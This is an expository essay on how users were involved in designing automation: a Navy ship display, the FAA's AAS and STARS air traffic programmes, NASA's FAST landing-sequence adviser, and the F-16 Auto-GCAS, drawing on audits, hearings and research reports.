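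More worryingly, officers disagreed about what clicking on an item in the response manager did. When asked, some thought they had given an order, while others thought they had only recorded that somebody had carried out the action. Many were also unsure whether the listed actions were recommendations or requirements. The designers had carefully distinguished between supporting a decision and automating it, but the officers could not reliably tell from the screen which one the display was doing. One item was to switch the ship's automatic close-range gun to a ready state, so an officer who clicked on it might wrongly believe the gun was ready.

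In September 1998 the display was still a prototype, and Schmorrow reported plans for a formal test aboard a ship in 1999. The programme's researchers also planned to study the display together with team training, as Johnston, Paris and Smith describe in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. It is unclear whether the design ever entered service with the fleet.

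## Controllers in two troubled American air traffic control programmes

The Navy's researchers could revise their prototype after each round of officers' comments. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, had to fit controllers' comments into contracts with prices and delivery dates. It made nearly opposite mistakes in two programmes. In the Advanced Automation System, it collected controllers' preferences but had no good way to decide among them. In that system's successor for airport approach control, it cut back controllers' evaluations to save time.

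The equipment in both programmes automated fairly little. Computers worked out each aircraft's position from radar data, labelled it on the screen and warned of possible conflicts, while controllers made the decisions and instructed pilots. The FAA wanted new displays partly so that it could add more capable tools later.

### Requirements that kept moving

The Advanced Automation System was meant to replace the workstations and computers in airport towers, approach control rooms and the centres that handle aircraft flying between airports. In 1983 the FAA expected it to cost $2.5 billion and to be complete in 1996, according to the transcript of a House Subcommittee on Aviation hearing, *FAA's Modernization Programs* (1998). By 1994 the estimate had risen to as much as $7.6 billion, with completion as late as 2003, and the FAA cancelled some parts of the programme and scaled back others.

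One difficulty was that preferences often changed with the group of controllers the developers asked, according to *Human Factors Lessons Learned*, an article about several air traffic systems. Controllers tend to prefer what suits the airspace they know. For example, a controller from a small airport among mountains might want terrain warnings in the middle of the screen, while one from New York might want that space clear for traffic, and both could be right about their own jobs. The article adds that controllers who volunteer for such projects are likely to be more experienced, more skilful and keener on technology than those who don't.

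People other than controllers also asked for more. James Oberstar, a congressman who had followed the programme for years, told the hearing that every new person who saw the en route display wanted a conflict alert, or wanted it in colour or flashing. He thought these were good ideas, but each one added software, cost and time. He had once told the head of the IBM division building the system that he wanted to nail the company's shoes to the floor.

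Another of Oberstar's stories seems to suggest the opposite. An IBM demonstrator had calmly told visiting members of Congress that a controller could send a message to an aircraft with 57 keystrokes. Sending one message to each of the 27 aircraft in Oberstar's example sector would therefore take 1,539 keystrokes. He concluded that IBM and the FAA had brought controllers in too late. The two stories are compatible if the developers often asked controllers what they wanted but seldom watched them handle realistic traffic. Both stories, though, are a legislator's recollections. Better consultation also could not have solved every problem. The original design aimed for "seven nines" of reliability, or about three seconds of failure a year, and the FAA later accepted five nines, or about five minutes.

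The MITRE Corporation, a research organisation that advises the FAA, reviewed the failure in September 1994. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (1997), an audit by the Department of Transportation, lists its five recommendations:

- Use prototypes to help developers understand what users need.
- Bring in teams of controllers at the right time, to avoid alienating them and having to redesign the system.
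- Involve human factors specialists throughout.
- Collect objective data to check both the controllers' opinions and the specialists' judgement.
- Set up a way of trading off the ideal design for users against what is technically and financially feasible.

### A faster purchase

The next system for approach control, which handles aircraft between about 5 and 50 miles from an airport, was the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS). In September 1996 the FAA gave Raytheon the contract. The FAA planned to install STARS at 172 facilities for $940 million, starting with Boston in December 1998.

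The existing equipment was ageing, so the FAA wanted the replacement quickly. Engineers estimated that developing and testing the software would take 32 months, but the FAA allowed 25. It also chose to buy a commercial system instead of commissioning a new one. Raytheon had developed that system for controllers in other countries, where traffic volume and airspace complexity were different.

FAA rules required human factors evaluations, but according to the programme's human factors plan of February 1995, the schedule left no time for "any human factors design development", and a commercial product might not suit a particular group of users. The FAA planned one evaluation of the original design but never carried it out. Controllers saw mainly paper prototypes, technical discussions and a few demonstrations. The programme had no formal procedure for recording problems, ranking them and deciding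 which to fix, so objections could accumulate with nobody required to settle them.

### What controllers noticed in 1997

In October 1997 a team of controllers from seven facilities visited Raytheon's laboratory to review the system. Development was nearly complete, and formal acceptance testing was due to start in January. Kenneth Mead, the department's inspector general, described the main complaints to Congress on 30 October.

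STARS presented information in opaque windows like those on an office computer, so an aircraft could pass behind one and disappear. A usability specialist would probably have objected to this too, but a controller knows that the hidden aircraft is moving, and that its pilot may be calling on the radio or a colleague may be trying to hand it over. In an office program, by contrast, a window usually covers a document that will still be there later. In a later simulation, controllers pushed the windows to the edges of the screen to avoid covering traffic, which took the windows out of their normal visual scan and meant longer trackball movements to reach them.

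On the old console, controllers changed the brightness of the display by turning a knob. STARS required four keystrokes and use of the trackball. Controllers knew that they could turn the knob while watching the traffic, whereas the new procedure made them look away, which they call heads-down time. An outsider who counted the steps might dismiss the difference as a second or two.

The old keyboard had its letters in alphabetical order, while the new one used the QWERTY layout. This was a problem for controllers because they had years of practice with the old layout and do some of their typing with one hand. Most outsiders, not knowing this, would call the new layout an improvement. Of the complaints, this one is the weakest evidence of bad design, because it depends on what the current staff are used to, and a recruit who had grown up with QWERTY might have complained about the old keyboard.

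The old display also drew a tail behind each aircraft to show where it had been. Controllers used the tail to judge how sharply an aircraft was turning, and they thought the widely spaced dots that replaced it in STARS were a poorer guide. A specialist would need to know how controllers read the display to notice this difference, because both versions could have met a requirement to show previous positions.

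The aircraft symbol had a similar fault. STARS drew a trapezoid whose size represented the uncertainty in the aircraft's position, which an engineer might reasonably consider less misleading than a simple blip. But the trapezoid rotated around the radar source as the aircraft moved, so an aircraft flying straight could appear to be turning. On approaches to parallel runways, controllers must also keep aircraft out of a protected zone. They pointed out that keeping the whole trapezoid out of the zone could mean spacing aircraft further apart than necessary.

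The last complaint was about the workstation's shelf. The contract required enough room for the keyboard, the trackball and two pads of paper. Raytheon's workstation technically met this requirement, but only if the controller moved the keyboard and trackball to an awkward position. A controller would have known that people make notes while they type, and that some facilities also use the space for flight strips, the paper slips that carry each flight's details.

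### Conflicting accounts of who set the requirements

These faults are harder to explain if controllers helped to specify STARS. The DOT Office of Inspector General said that controllers and maintenance technicians were "effectively involved" in developing the requirements. A member of the controllers' union led the working group that produced them, and controllers also took part in selecting Raytheon. *Human Factors Lessons Learned*, by contrast, says line controllers had minimal involvement in the requirements. Michael McNally, the union's president, told the 1998 hearing that controllers had joined previous projects only at the end.

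The disagreement may be partly about who counts as involved. "Line controllers" may mean only a broad range of controllers who still handle traffic every day, rather than a union member leading a working group. McNally had a reason to stress the union's exclusion, and the inspector general's testimony doesn't include how many controllers contributed or which facilities they came from.

Fuller involvement at that stage might not have exposed most of the faults. A requirement for a shelf with room for two pads of paper can seem adequate until someone has to work at the shelf. Controllers needed to try Raytheon's design, but for about a year after the contract the FAA did not ask controllers from a wide range of facilities to evaluate it. The union's representatives had only an advisory role.

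### The joint evaluation

After the October hearing, the FAA organised a joint evaluation in less than two months. The STARS Human Factors Team's *Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System Human Factors Review* (1997) describes the evaluation. Twelve controllers from 11 approach control facilities, averaging 14 years' experience, spent the week of 8 December at an FAA laboratory with seven human factors specialists. They tested an early version of STARS that connected the new displays to the existing computers.

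The controllers trained for the first two days. Over the next two, they handled simulated Boston traffic at four workstations in six one-hour runs. They worked in teams of three, with one person controlling, another observing and the third taking over halfway through. The handover made them use functions they might not otherwise have needed. After each run, a specialist led a discussion of the problems the controllers had noticed, and on the fifth day they reviewed the combined list.

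The final list had 98 issues in nine categories. Controllers rated how well the system supported their work at an average of 1.8 out of 7. Some findings came from observation, such as controllers concentrating so hard on one menu window that they missed aircraft their colleagues were handing over. In another case, controllers entered an old command called Quick Look while the cursor was in one of the new windows. The system instead changed the length of the lines joining labels to aircraft, without indicating that it had carried out a different command. This is the same kind of mode confusion that affects aircrews.

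The team acknowledged several weaknesses. It had not compared STARS with the old system or measured how well controllers performed. People new to STARS would have been a better test, but there was too little time to train them fully, so the team chose controllers who already had some experience of it. Even after the two days of training, the controllers estimated that they had used some version of STARS for only seven hours on average. Some of the problems may have come from the simulation. The prototype had a recessed alphabetical keyboard and the old type of trackball, so the team could not tell whether a QWERTY keyboard slowed anyone down.

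Controllers' representatives asked the team leader not to give out a questionnaire about the training. A union representative instead supplied a statement that the training had been adequate and that the equipment and software design must be to blame. That left less evidence on whether some problems were due to unfamiliarity. The specialists' answers are some evidence that unfamiliarity was not the only cause, because they were more favourable than the controllers' but still mostly negative.

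The count of 98 is also a poor measure of severity because the list doesn't rank the issues. They include position dots that stayed on screen after an aircraft had landed and display settings that changed when a controller switched to the emergency backup. Two evaluations of the technicians' maintenance workstation produced a further 106 issues. A second volume by the STARS Human Factors Team lists 89 of these from an earlier study and assigns them priorities. The high-priority faults included an alarm that a user could turn down to zero and a backup system with no audible alarms.

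By early March 1998 the FAA had designs that users accepted for 87 of the 98 controller issues, but the contractor had solutions for only 47 of the 106 maintenance issues. The controller designs included a toolbar, knobs, function keys, the recessed alphabetical keyboard and aircraft symbols more like the old ones. Mead (1998), in *Air Traffic Control Modernization*, warned that the FAA still had to work out the cost and schedule of the solutions. It also needed criteria for deciding when "enough is enough", since users would never agree completely on what to fix or how. Without such criteria, STARS could have drifted as the Advanced Automation System had.

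### What the redesign cost

In October 1997 the only repair with an available estimate was making the windows transparent, which was expected to take two months and cost $1 million. The full redesign was much harder. GAO's *National Airspace System* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that Raytheon's commercial software tightly coupled the code that drew the display with the code that calculated aircraft positions, so Raytheon had to separate them before it could change the display efficiently.

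GAO's figures show how the plan changed. The last column divides the total cost by the number of facilities.

| Estimate | Facilities | First site | Last site | Total cost | Cost per facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 172 | 1998 | 2005 | $940 million | $5.5 million |
| October 1999 | 188 | 2002 | 2008 | $1.4 billion | $7.4 million |
| March 2002 | 74 | 2002 | 2005 | $1.33 billion | $18 million |

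The lower total in 2002 covered less work, because the FAA had removed more than half of the facilities from the plan.

Nextgov's *New air traffic control system highlights need to consider human factors* (2001) attributes the whole increase from $940 million to $1.4 billion to fixing human factors problems. That may overstate their cost. Nextgov's *FAA agrees to $270M fix* (2000) reports that the FAA agreed in May 2000 to spend $270 million on changes that answered controllers' complaints. If the 1999 estimate already allowed for that work, the work accounts for 59 per cent of the $460 million increase. The new plan also covered 16 more facilities and ran three years longer. Some of the extra time resulted from the redesign, because the FAA had decided to introduce the system in stages so that staff could get used to it. The redesign therefore probably cost between $270 million and $460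 million.

Part of the delay began before the controllers complained. Between August and December 1996, the contractor's estimate of the new code required rose from 124,000 to 140,000 lines, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control*. Raytheon then missed a software deadline on 1 September 1997. It had been slow to hire developers, had more software to write than expected and was writing it more slowly than planned. By March 1998 the software was nearly five months late, so Boston would probably have missed its December opening even if the controllers had had no complaints. But the first deployment slipped by about four years, and GAO says the FAA approved the 1999 schedule to give Raytheon time to fix the interface.

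STARS later had other problems. Tests in May 2001 produced more than 500 trouble reports, 189 of them critical, according to Stefani (2001) in *Status Report on the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System*. A new digital radar that STARS needed was showing false aircraft. The cost estimate had risen by another $171 million, to $1.57 billion. Some of the software faults may have been in code written for the redesign, so the causes cannot be separated cleanly. The FAA also spent about $90.5 million on interim equipment while it waited.

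Common ARTS, an interim upgrade of the old system, raises doubts about whether all the changes controllers requested for STARS were necessary. It was running without them at some of the busiest facilities, including New York, Atlanta and Chicago. When Lockheed Martin offered it as an alternative in 2001, the FAA added 24 per cent to the price, partly for work on the interface. Stefani objected that the FAA had not explained why a system already in use at six of its busiest facilities needed that work. Some of the requests for STARS may have had more to do with familiarity than with safety. But Common ARTS grew out of the system controllers knew, and may have kept many of the features they missed in STARS.

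### Structured involvement and performance data

By 2001 Mead was telling Congress that "you can't just have a meeting" about human factors. *Human Factors Lessons Learned* describes an alternative called structured user involvement, in which users have a defined role at each stage and a specific task, such as trying a prototype and completing a questionnaire. They work with human factors specialists and represent the full range of people who will use the system, because it has to suit "a below average controller on a bad day". Researchers then check users' opinions against measurements of performance, because people do not always work best with the design they prefer.

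The article illustrates the value of measurement with an early cockpit collision-avoidance system that gave pilots negative instructions such as "Don't Climb". In simulations, pilots responded wrongly half the time, for instance by climbing, though they might well have called the instructions clear if shown them on paper. The developers removed all the negative instructions.

This approach would have helped with some of the Advanced Automation System's problems. If two groups of controllers wanted different displays, the developers could have timed both groups using each display with the same traffic, which would have given them a reason to choose one and stop. A trial with realistic traffic would also have quickly exposed the 57-keystroke message. The approach would have done nothing about the reliability target and little about the software estimates.

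The FAA had this advice before it planned STARS, since MITRE's review came out five months before the human factors plan. If the FAA had tried the commercial product with controllers before signing the contract, it could have discovered the opaque windows and the awkward shelf while it was still free to choose another supplier. *Human Factors Lessons Learned* cites a landing-sequence tool from the same years as a project that involved controllers properly.

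A closer comparison is the Display System Replacement, the en route part of the Advanced Automation System that survived the 1994 restructuring. In 1996 the FAA signed agreements with the controllers' union that required a scientific evaluation of the interface and set up a working group to resolve disputes. In March 1998 the project was on schedule and within budget. However, it had also inherited the usable part of ten years of development work, and McNally thought it too had been heading for rejection until the dispute over STARS changed the FAA's approach.

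When the FAA repaired STARS, it adopted structured evaluation more readily than performance measurement. The December evaluation had scripted tasks, rotating teams and specialists to organise the findings, but 87 issues counted as solved once the FAA had designs that users accepted. The human factors team had recommended a later test to compare controllers' performance on the new and old systems. It had also suggested studying how each keyboard would affect operations and training, but by March 1998 the joint working group had already recommended the alphabetical one.

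## Controllers and engineers building a landing-sequence adviser together

In 1968 Martin and Willett reported on a computer system that advised approach controllers on which speeds and headings to give arriving aircraft. In tests with traffic, the landing rate and the controllers' workload both went up, and the controllers rejected the system.

Lee and Davis (1995), in *The Development of the Final Approach Spacing Tool (FAST)*, argue that parts of the earlier design were sound but that the technology of the time couldn't provide an adequate interface. They were working on a successor, FAST, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. FAST works out a landing order, a runway, and speeds and headings for arriving aircraft, and shows them to controllers as advisories. It automated more than the two workstation programmes of the same period.

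NASA brought in controllers once it had early software to show them. Lee and Davis wanted to avoid repeating a problem with the Advanced Automation System, where controllers who joined late had focused on the screen rather than on how the system would handle traffic.

Much of the work took place in simulations based on recorded radar traffic from Dallas/Fort Worth. Two "feeder" controllers merged the streams of aircraft arriving from the east and the west, and three "final" controllers each lined aircraft up for one runway. Together they handled 80 to 100 arrivals an hour, as in a real rush, and spoke by headset to people in another part of the laboratory who played the pilots. Afterwards the controllers and engineers discussed the main decisions, often while watching a replay.

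### Three groups of controllers

Retired controllers from facilities around San Francisco tried the earliest versions in simulations held several days a week. They could tell the engineers whether the basic information was easy to pick out and how controllers in general would react to the advice. In controlled studies, FAST reduced their reported workload and the number of commands they gave to aircraft. But they had a limited understanding of how Dallas/Fort Worth worked, where NASA planned to hold the first live test.

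Dallas/Fort Worth then supplied three controllers, a supervisor and a training specialist, who evaluated the software every six to eight weeks. They knew the local procedures and what very heavy traffic was like. But after two years it became clear they were describing their own style of control, which was not necessarily typical of the facility. With only five people, the engineers would have had trouble telling a local procedure from a habit that a few colleagues shared.

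NASA also needed more trained people for the live test, so it formed a larger Assessment Team of six controllers and two supervisors. Three controllers came from each half of the arrival operation, and their opinions varied more. Some were pleasantly surprised that they could land more aircraft without feeling taxed, while others thought they managed well without automation. They also used techniques the engineers had not seen before. Their main job was to judge when FAST was ready for live traffic, which the retired controllers could not have done for an airport they didn't know.

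### How the controllers changed the advice

*Design of a final approach spacing tool for TRACON air traffic control* describes the original plan, which let controllers choose among several levels of help, from predicted timing errors to speed and heading advice. The five-person team recommended splitting the tool in two. Passive FAST would give only the landing order and the runway. Active FAST, which NASA would test later, would add speeds and headings, the kind of advice that controllers had rejected in the 1960s.

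The team also corrected an assumption the engineers had built into the software, that advice which reduced delay would also reduce controllers' work. Such advice sometimes made the traffic more complicated. Workload depended on the number of aircraft, their types, the shape of the airspace and how much controllers had to coordinate with one another. For example, moving a flight to a runway on the far side of the airport might save it two minutes but require two controllers to confer at their busiest moment.

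Davis et al. (1997) describe rules for choosing a runway that weigh workload as well as performance. The rules draw on more than 2,000 hours of simulation with controllers. Judging when a shorter delay is worth an extra conversation requires experience controlling traffic.

The software also changed controllers' minds. FAST sometimes advised sending aircraft from the southeast over the airport to a runway on the west side. Under the existing procedure, they would have taken a different route to the west side or landed on the east. The facility did not usually favour the overhead route, but the team found that it relieved the controller handling the east runway and could help the whole operation. If the engineers had treated the controllers' preference as a requirement, they would have removed some of the tool's most useful advice.

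### Jobs, liability and interesting work

The team was cautious about speeds and headings for more than technical reasons. Its members worried that their involvement would imply that controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth were inefficient, and that the FAA might respond to automation by cutting staff. Their reputations at the facility depended on how FAST turned out. They also feared that the FAA would require controllers to follow the advice and still hold them responsible for the consequences, and that software would take over the interesting parts of the job.

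They mentioned some of these concerns openly, but others came out only after many months. Lee and Davis say this caution led directly to the recommendation to test the passive version first. The team became much more favourable over three years, as the software improved and the developers addressed the other worries, so immature software probably wasn't the only reason for its caution.

This makes expert advice harder to interpret. A controller who objects to heading advice may mean that the calculations are poor, or that a bad heading could end a career. Better software would help with the first problem, but the second needs a rule about who is responsible. The split helped with both because a runway number lets the controller decide how to get the aircraft there, so it is less like an order and leaves more of the skilled work to a person.

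The developers learned to offer reassurance as well as benefits, and to show that they understood the work at Dallas/Fort Worth. By 1995 the controllers were promoting FAST to their colleagues. This helped prepare the facility, but some of the people evaluating the tool were now also advocating for it.

### Shadowing live traffic

The team's opinion changed most during shadowing. FAST processed live traffic and displayed its advice on a separate screen while the controllers on duty worked without it. The team and the engineers watched from a site near the airport and listened to the radio. During rushes, they often saw controllers overload one side of the airport when FAST would have spread the aircraft more evenly. They also saw where FAST needed to fit local procedures better.

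According to Lee and Davis, more experienced controllers would have balanced the runways better by using routes like the one over the airport. This may explain why the software's benefits had not been obvious earlier, since a team of skilled controllers testing it on themselves could easily underestimate how much it would help a less experienced colleague.

Shadowing has a limitation that also affected the plan for Active FAST. Robinson and Isaacson (2002), in *Development of a Closed-Loop Testing Method for a Next-Generation Terminal Area Automation*, explain that it suits landing orders and runways, because researchers can assess a predicted order even when nobody is following it. It is less suited to speeds and headings. If the software advises a right turn, but the controller on duty can't see the advice and keeps the aircraft flying straight, the aircraft soon leaves the path the software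 had planned, and nobody can tell whether the turn would have produced the right gap.

Even for a landing order, shadowing cannot measure how much work it takes to carry out the plan. An order may look better than the one the controllers chose but take many more instructions to achieve. Only a simulation or a live test can show this.

### A scale for acceptance

The FAA had no guidelines for deciding when a tool developed in this way was ready for use, and the engineers' measures of delay gave too little information about workload. Human factors specialists therefore created the Controller Acceptance Rating Scale. They adapted it from the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. Both scales rate the person and the machine working together.

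The controller answers a series of questions and ends with a rating from 1 to 10:

- Is the system controllable? If aircraft cannot be kept safely apart, the rating is 1.
- Is it tolerable? Ratings of 2 to 4 mean that it has major deficiencies, and that controllers cannot perform adequately with a reasonable workload.
- Is it satisfactory? Ratings of 5 to 7 mean that it is usable but needs improvement.
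- How acceptable is it? Ratings of 8 to 10 range from "mildly unpleasant deficiencies" to almost complete agreement with the advice.

Controllers also explain each rating and say how confident they are in it, since a simulation may have been unrealistic or given them too little information to judge.

*Development and Validation of the Controller Acceptance Rating Scale (CARS)* (Lee, Kerns and Bone, 2001) checked the scale against 166 ratings from the later live test. Controllers gave higher ratings when they felt less frustrated and the work took less effort. Five questions about workload together accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The rest could reflect other things that matter to controllers, such as job satisfaction, but some of it is presumably noise.

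Lee and colleagues also report an experiment in which 12 controllers used the scale to rate a different tool, which predicts conflicts between aircraft at high altitude. For one of the two controllers in each pair, the tool made less structured traffic significantly more acceptable, while the workload questionnaire showed no effect. The scale therefore seems to measure something that the workload questionnaire does not. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because the samples were small.

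### The live test in 1996

Controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth used Passive FAST on real traffic over six months in 1996. *The Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool (pFAST) Human Factors Operational Assessment* (Lee and Sanford, 1998) compares 25 arrival rushes in which controllers used the tool with 12 in which they did not. By then the Assessment Team had eight controllers and one supervisor.

FAST added a line to the label beside each aircraft on the radar screen. The line showed the aircraft's place in the landing order and, if FAST recommended a runway other than the default, that runway's number. The controller accepted or rejected the recommended runway with a keyboard entry. If the controller chose a different runway, the software updated the landing order.

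*Operational Test Results of the Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool* (Davis, Sanford and colleagues, 1997) reports that the airport handled over 13 per cent more traffic with no negative effect on safety. Controllers reported that their workload was about the same as usual. Early simulations had shown a reduction in workload, but the result was still a clear improvement on the 1960s system, which had raised landing rates only by making controllers work harder.

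The controllers also said that they did not have to coordinate with each other more than usual, but two observers in the control room recorded 8.6 discussions of runway assignments per rush with FAST and 2.5 without it. Controllers also talked significantly more about landing order and spacing. They made only about half as many "point-outs", in which a controller arranges to send an aircraft through a colleague's airspace while keeping control of it. Some of the extra talk probably came from the novelty of the advice and from the test itself.

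The average acceptance rating was 7.82. Lee and Sanford round this to 8, the lowest rating that describes the system as acceptable without calling for improvement, but an average below 8 means that some ratings were 7 or lower. They give no rating for the same work without FAST, so the average does not show whether controllers preferred FAST to their usual way of working.

Many of the controllers' comments were about the landing order, and they disagreed with some of the sequences, including ones that would have required one aircraft to overtake another. Lee and Sanford suggest that the controllers may have expected perfection, and point out that they mostly followed the advice. They also note that some disagreement was inevitable because FAST took account of traffic that an individual controller could not see. These explanations are plausible, but controllers may follow advice they disagree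 with. FAST also revised the order when a controller changed a runway, so some of the apparent agreement may have come from FAST adjusting to the controllers' decisions.

Controllers on the west side of the airport rated FAST significantly higher than those on the east side did, although the two groups reported similar workloads. The east side was usually busier. If traffic caused the difference, FAST was less acceptable where controllers needed more help, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

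The first of the test's two larger weaknesses was the choice of participants. The developers wanted evaluators who knew the tool and the thinking behind it, so nearly all the ratings came from people who had helped refine it. These people had also helped define the terms on the rating scale and review the questionnaires, and they chose the two substitutes who filled in when the team was short-staffed. Most of their colleagues knew little about FAST, and some blamed it for faults in the facility's own equipment even when FAST was switched off.

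The other weakness was the weather, which was more uniform during the FAST rushes than during the comparison rushes. For safety, the facility had to limit testing when conditions were severe or unpredictable. This could have made the tool look better than it was, and it gave controllers little chance to find out how well the advice would work in a storm.

### Storms, rerouting and the end of the project

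After the test, the FAA planned to install FAST at five to ten approach control facilities within five years (Davis, Tobias and colleagues, 1996, *Operational Test Results of the Final Approach Spacing Tool*). It later settled on six. GAO reports that controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth had a prototype from February 1999.

AIN's *Free flight's fast slows down* reports that controllers then complained that FAST could not automatically cope with major route changes during thunderstorms, or with rerouting outside its normal limits. The test had largely avoided these conditions. A storm can close a usual arrival path within minutes, forcing controllers to send aircraft along routes they would not otherwise use. If the adviser keeps calculating from the normal routes, it gives them bad advice when they have the least time to check it.

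The landing order also remained a problem. When auditors visited for the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Free Flight Phase 1 Technologies* (2001), the Dallas/Fort Worth displays no longer showed it because of technical problems and controllers' concerns, although the auditors considered it one of the tool's most important benefits. Controllers had pointed to the same feature in their 1996 comments, so the explanation that they had simply expected perfection looks weaker.

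The FAA stopped work on Passive FAST in September 2001, and officials told the auditors that controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth no longer used it. One option for replacing it was to show runway assignments on a separate monitor, without a landing order.

The later estimate of the benefit was also much smaller. The FAA told the auditors that FAST had let Dallas/Fort Worth accept about 2.5 more aircraft an hour, or about 3 per cent more at 80 to 100 arrivals an hour. The earlier estimate of 13 per cent would have meant 10 to 13 more aircraft. The figures are not directly comparable, because the larger one came from selected rush periods and the airport opened another arrival runway in October 1996. Still, 3 per cent is a modest gain from a tool that was difficult to install elsewhere.

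Installing FAST at other airports was difficult because NASA had built the software around Dallas/Fort Worth. The prototype could not easily accommodate different runways, restrictions and procedures, and the busy airspace around Los Angeles was especially hard to handle. GAO adds that FAST depended on other automated systems that the FAA still had to design, and that cost was another obstacle to further installations.

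The controllers' involvement may have contributed to this problem. Each local procedure they added made FAST more useful at their airport, and possibly harder to move to another. The developers had recognised that five people could not represent all the controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth, but they responded by recruiting more people from the same facility. Controllers from two or three other airports might have shown much earlier which rules were general and which were local. This might not have prevented the delays, though, because the auditors also blamed the FAA and NASA for misjudging how mature the technology was.

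Acceptance by a small team also did not guarantee acceptance by the workforce. Controllers tended to trust their own judgement more than new FAA technology, partly because earlier projects had gone badly. Their union contract required the FAA to negotiate over new tools, a requirement that the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General described as essentially a power of veto. The auditors wanted agreements to cover training, overtime and controllers' liability if use of a tool led to an error, a question the five-person team had raised years earlier. But agreements alone were not enough, as the FAA and the union had signed a national one on Passive FAST in May 2000, and Dallas/Fort Worth also had a local one.

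In 2002, Active FAST was still a research project, and NASA was testing its calculations in a simulation without controllers or pilots, in which every aircraft followed the advice exactly. Robinson and Isaacson point out that such a test can check whether the advice keeps aircraft apart, but not whether controllers would find it usable.

NASA later developed Terminal Sequencing and Spacing, another tool for the same part of the flight, and announced that the FAA was deploying it. FAA slides with milestones for 2022 to 2024 list the tool as "on hold" in the Northwest Mountain and Southwest areas.

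## Fighter pilots and the system that takes control to avoid the ground

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) acts without waiting for the pilot's agreement, whereas controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth could reject any advice from FAST. When Auto-GCAS calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. Pilots can switch it off before or during a flight, so its designers had to find out what would persuade them to leave it on.

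The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot has not noticed the danger or cannot respond to it. The pilot may not know which way is up, or may have passed out in a hard turn, when g-force drains blood from the brain. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied air force who lost consciousness this way in an F-16 and survived because the system recovered the aircraft.

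### How the system predicts a crash

Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe five steps:

1. The navigation system works out where the aircraft is on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer projects the aircraft's path across the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby terrain, taking account of how the aircraft is manoeuvring.
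4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it flies a last-second recovery and returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear.

The computer also models the recovery. Suppose an F-16 is descending towards a ridge. As long as a pull-up started now would clear the ridge with some margin, the system can leave the pilot in control. It takes control when that margin is almost gone.

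Development began in 1984 with a version that relied on a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground below and gives little warning of a ridge ahead. Stored terrain maps replaced the altimeter between 1990 and 1992.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. In *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) thought the main weakness of these systems was the number of nuisance warnings, which pilots quickly learned to ignore or stopped by switching the equipment off. A warning also can't help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented one may pull the wrong way. Niedober and colleagues credit warning systems with greatly reducing these accidents across aviation, but a Defense Department analysis in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate for the department's fighter and attack aircraft had not changed despite numerous ground warning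 systems.

### Three rules in order of priority

The designers ranked their requirements:

1. Do no harm. The system must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft.
2. Do not impede. It must not interfere with the mission.
3. Avoid collision.

Putting crash prevention last makes sense even in a system built for that purpose, because a pilot who finds the system annoying can turn it off. The designers expected Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened before. If pilots switched it off for half of their risky flying, that figure would fall to about 49 per cent. A system that prevented only 80 per cent of crashes, but that everyone left on, would save more lives.

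The second rule therefore needed a precise definition. Engineers could calculate the last moment at which an F-16 could pull up and miss a hill, but only pilots could tell them how much earlier a takeover would have to come to feel like interference.

### How pilots set the threshold

The team answered this with flight tests, which Niedober and colleagues date to 1997. Test pilots flew at terrain under different conditions, pulled up by hand when they reached their comfort limit, and then rated how anxious they had felt at that point. The team used the ratings to check the measurement, because a pilot who accidentally pulled up too late would report more anxiety than intended, and one who pulled up too early would report less.

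This method was better than asking pilots how many seconds of warning they would like, because a pilot in an office can't reliably judge how different one second and two would feel with a hillside approaching. In the air, the pilot only had to act, and the instruments recorded the time.

The tests showed that pilots accept an avoidance manoeuvre if it is both aggressive and timely. An aggressive manoeuvre uses much of the aircraft's available manoeuvring capability. A timely one begins late enough that the pilot does not consider it a nuisance, but early enough to avoid hitting the ground. The two conditions depend on each other because a gentler pull-up has to start sooner. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats "timely and aggressive" as the consensus definition of a nuisance-free intervention.

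The nuisance budget is the time between the earliest takeover that pilots will accept and the last moment when a maximum-performance recovery could still clear the ground. For the F-16, it was 1.5 seconds. The timeline below counts down to that last moment.

| Seconds left | Situation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Even an alert pilot needs a warning by now to begin a proper recovery reliably |
| 1.5 | The nuisance budget begins, and pilots will accept an automatic pull-up |
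| 0 | An immediate full-strength pull-up would just clear the ground |

An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second (roughly 485 knots) covers 375 metres in 1.5 seconds. The designers had to keep the system's combined error within that interval, including errors in the terrain map, the aircraft's measured position and its predicted pull-up. If the combined error were larger, the system would have to take control earlier than pilots would accept or risk acting too late to avoid the ground.

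Earlier projects had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, which is a poor measure of danger. An F-16 flying level at 500 feet over a desert can continue safely as long as the desert stays flat, while one in a steep dive at 5,000 feet may have only a few seconds left. A height limit low enough to leave the first pilot alone would be too low to save the second. Time until the last possible recovery accounts for speed, dive angle and the shape of the terrain.

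Measuring time also seemed to make the result applicable to other aircraft. A heavy aircraft needs more room to pull up than a fighter, but the calculation of the last possible recovery already accounts for this. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the "timely" part of the rule is the same for all aircraft, though it may not be the same for all pilots.

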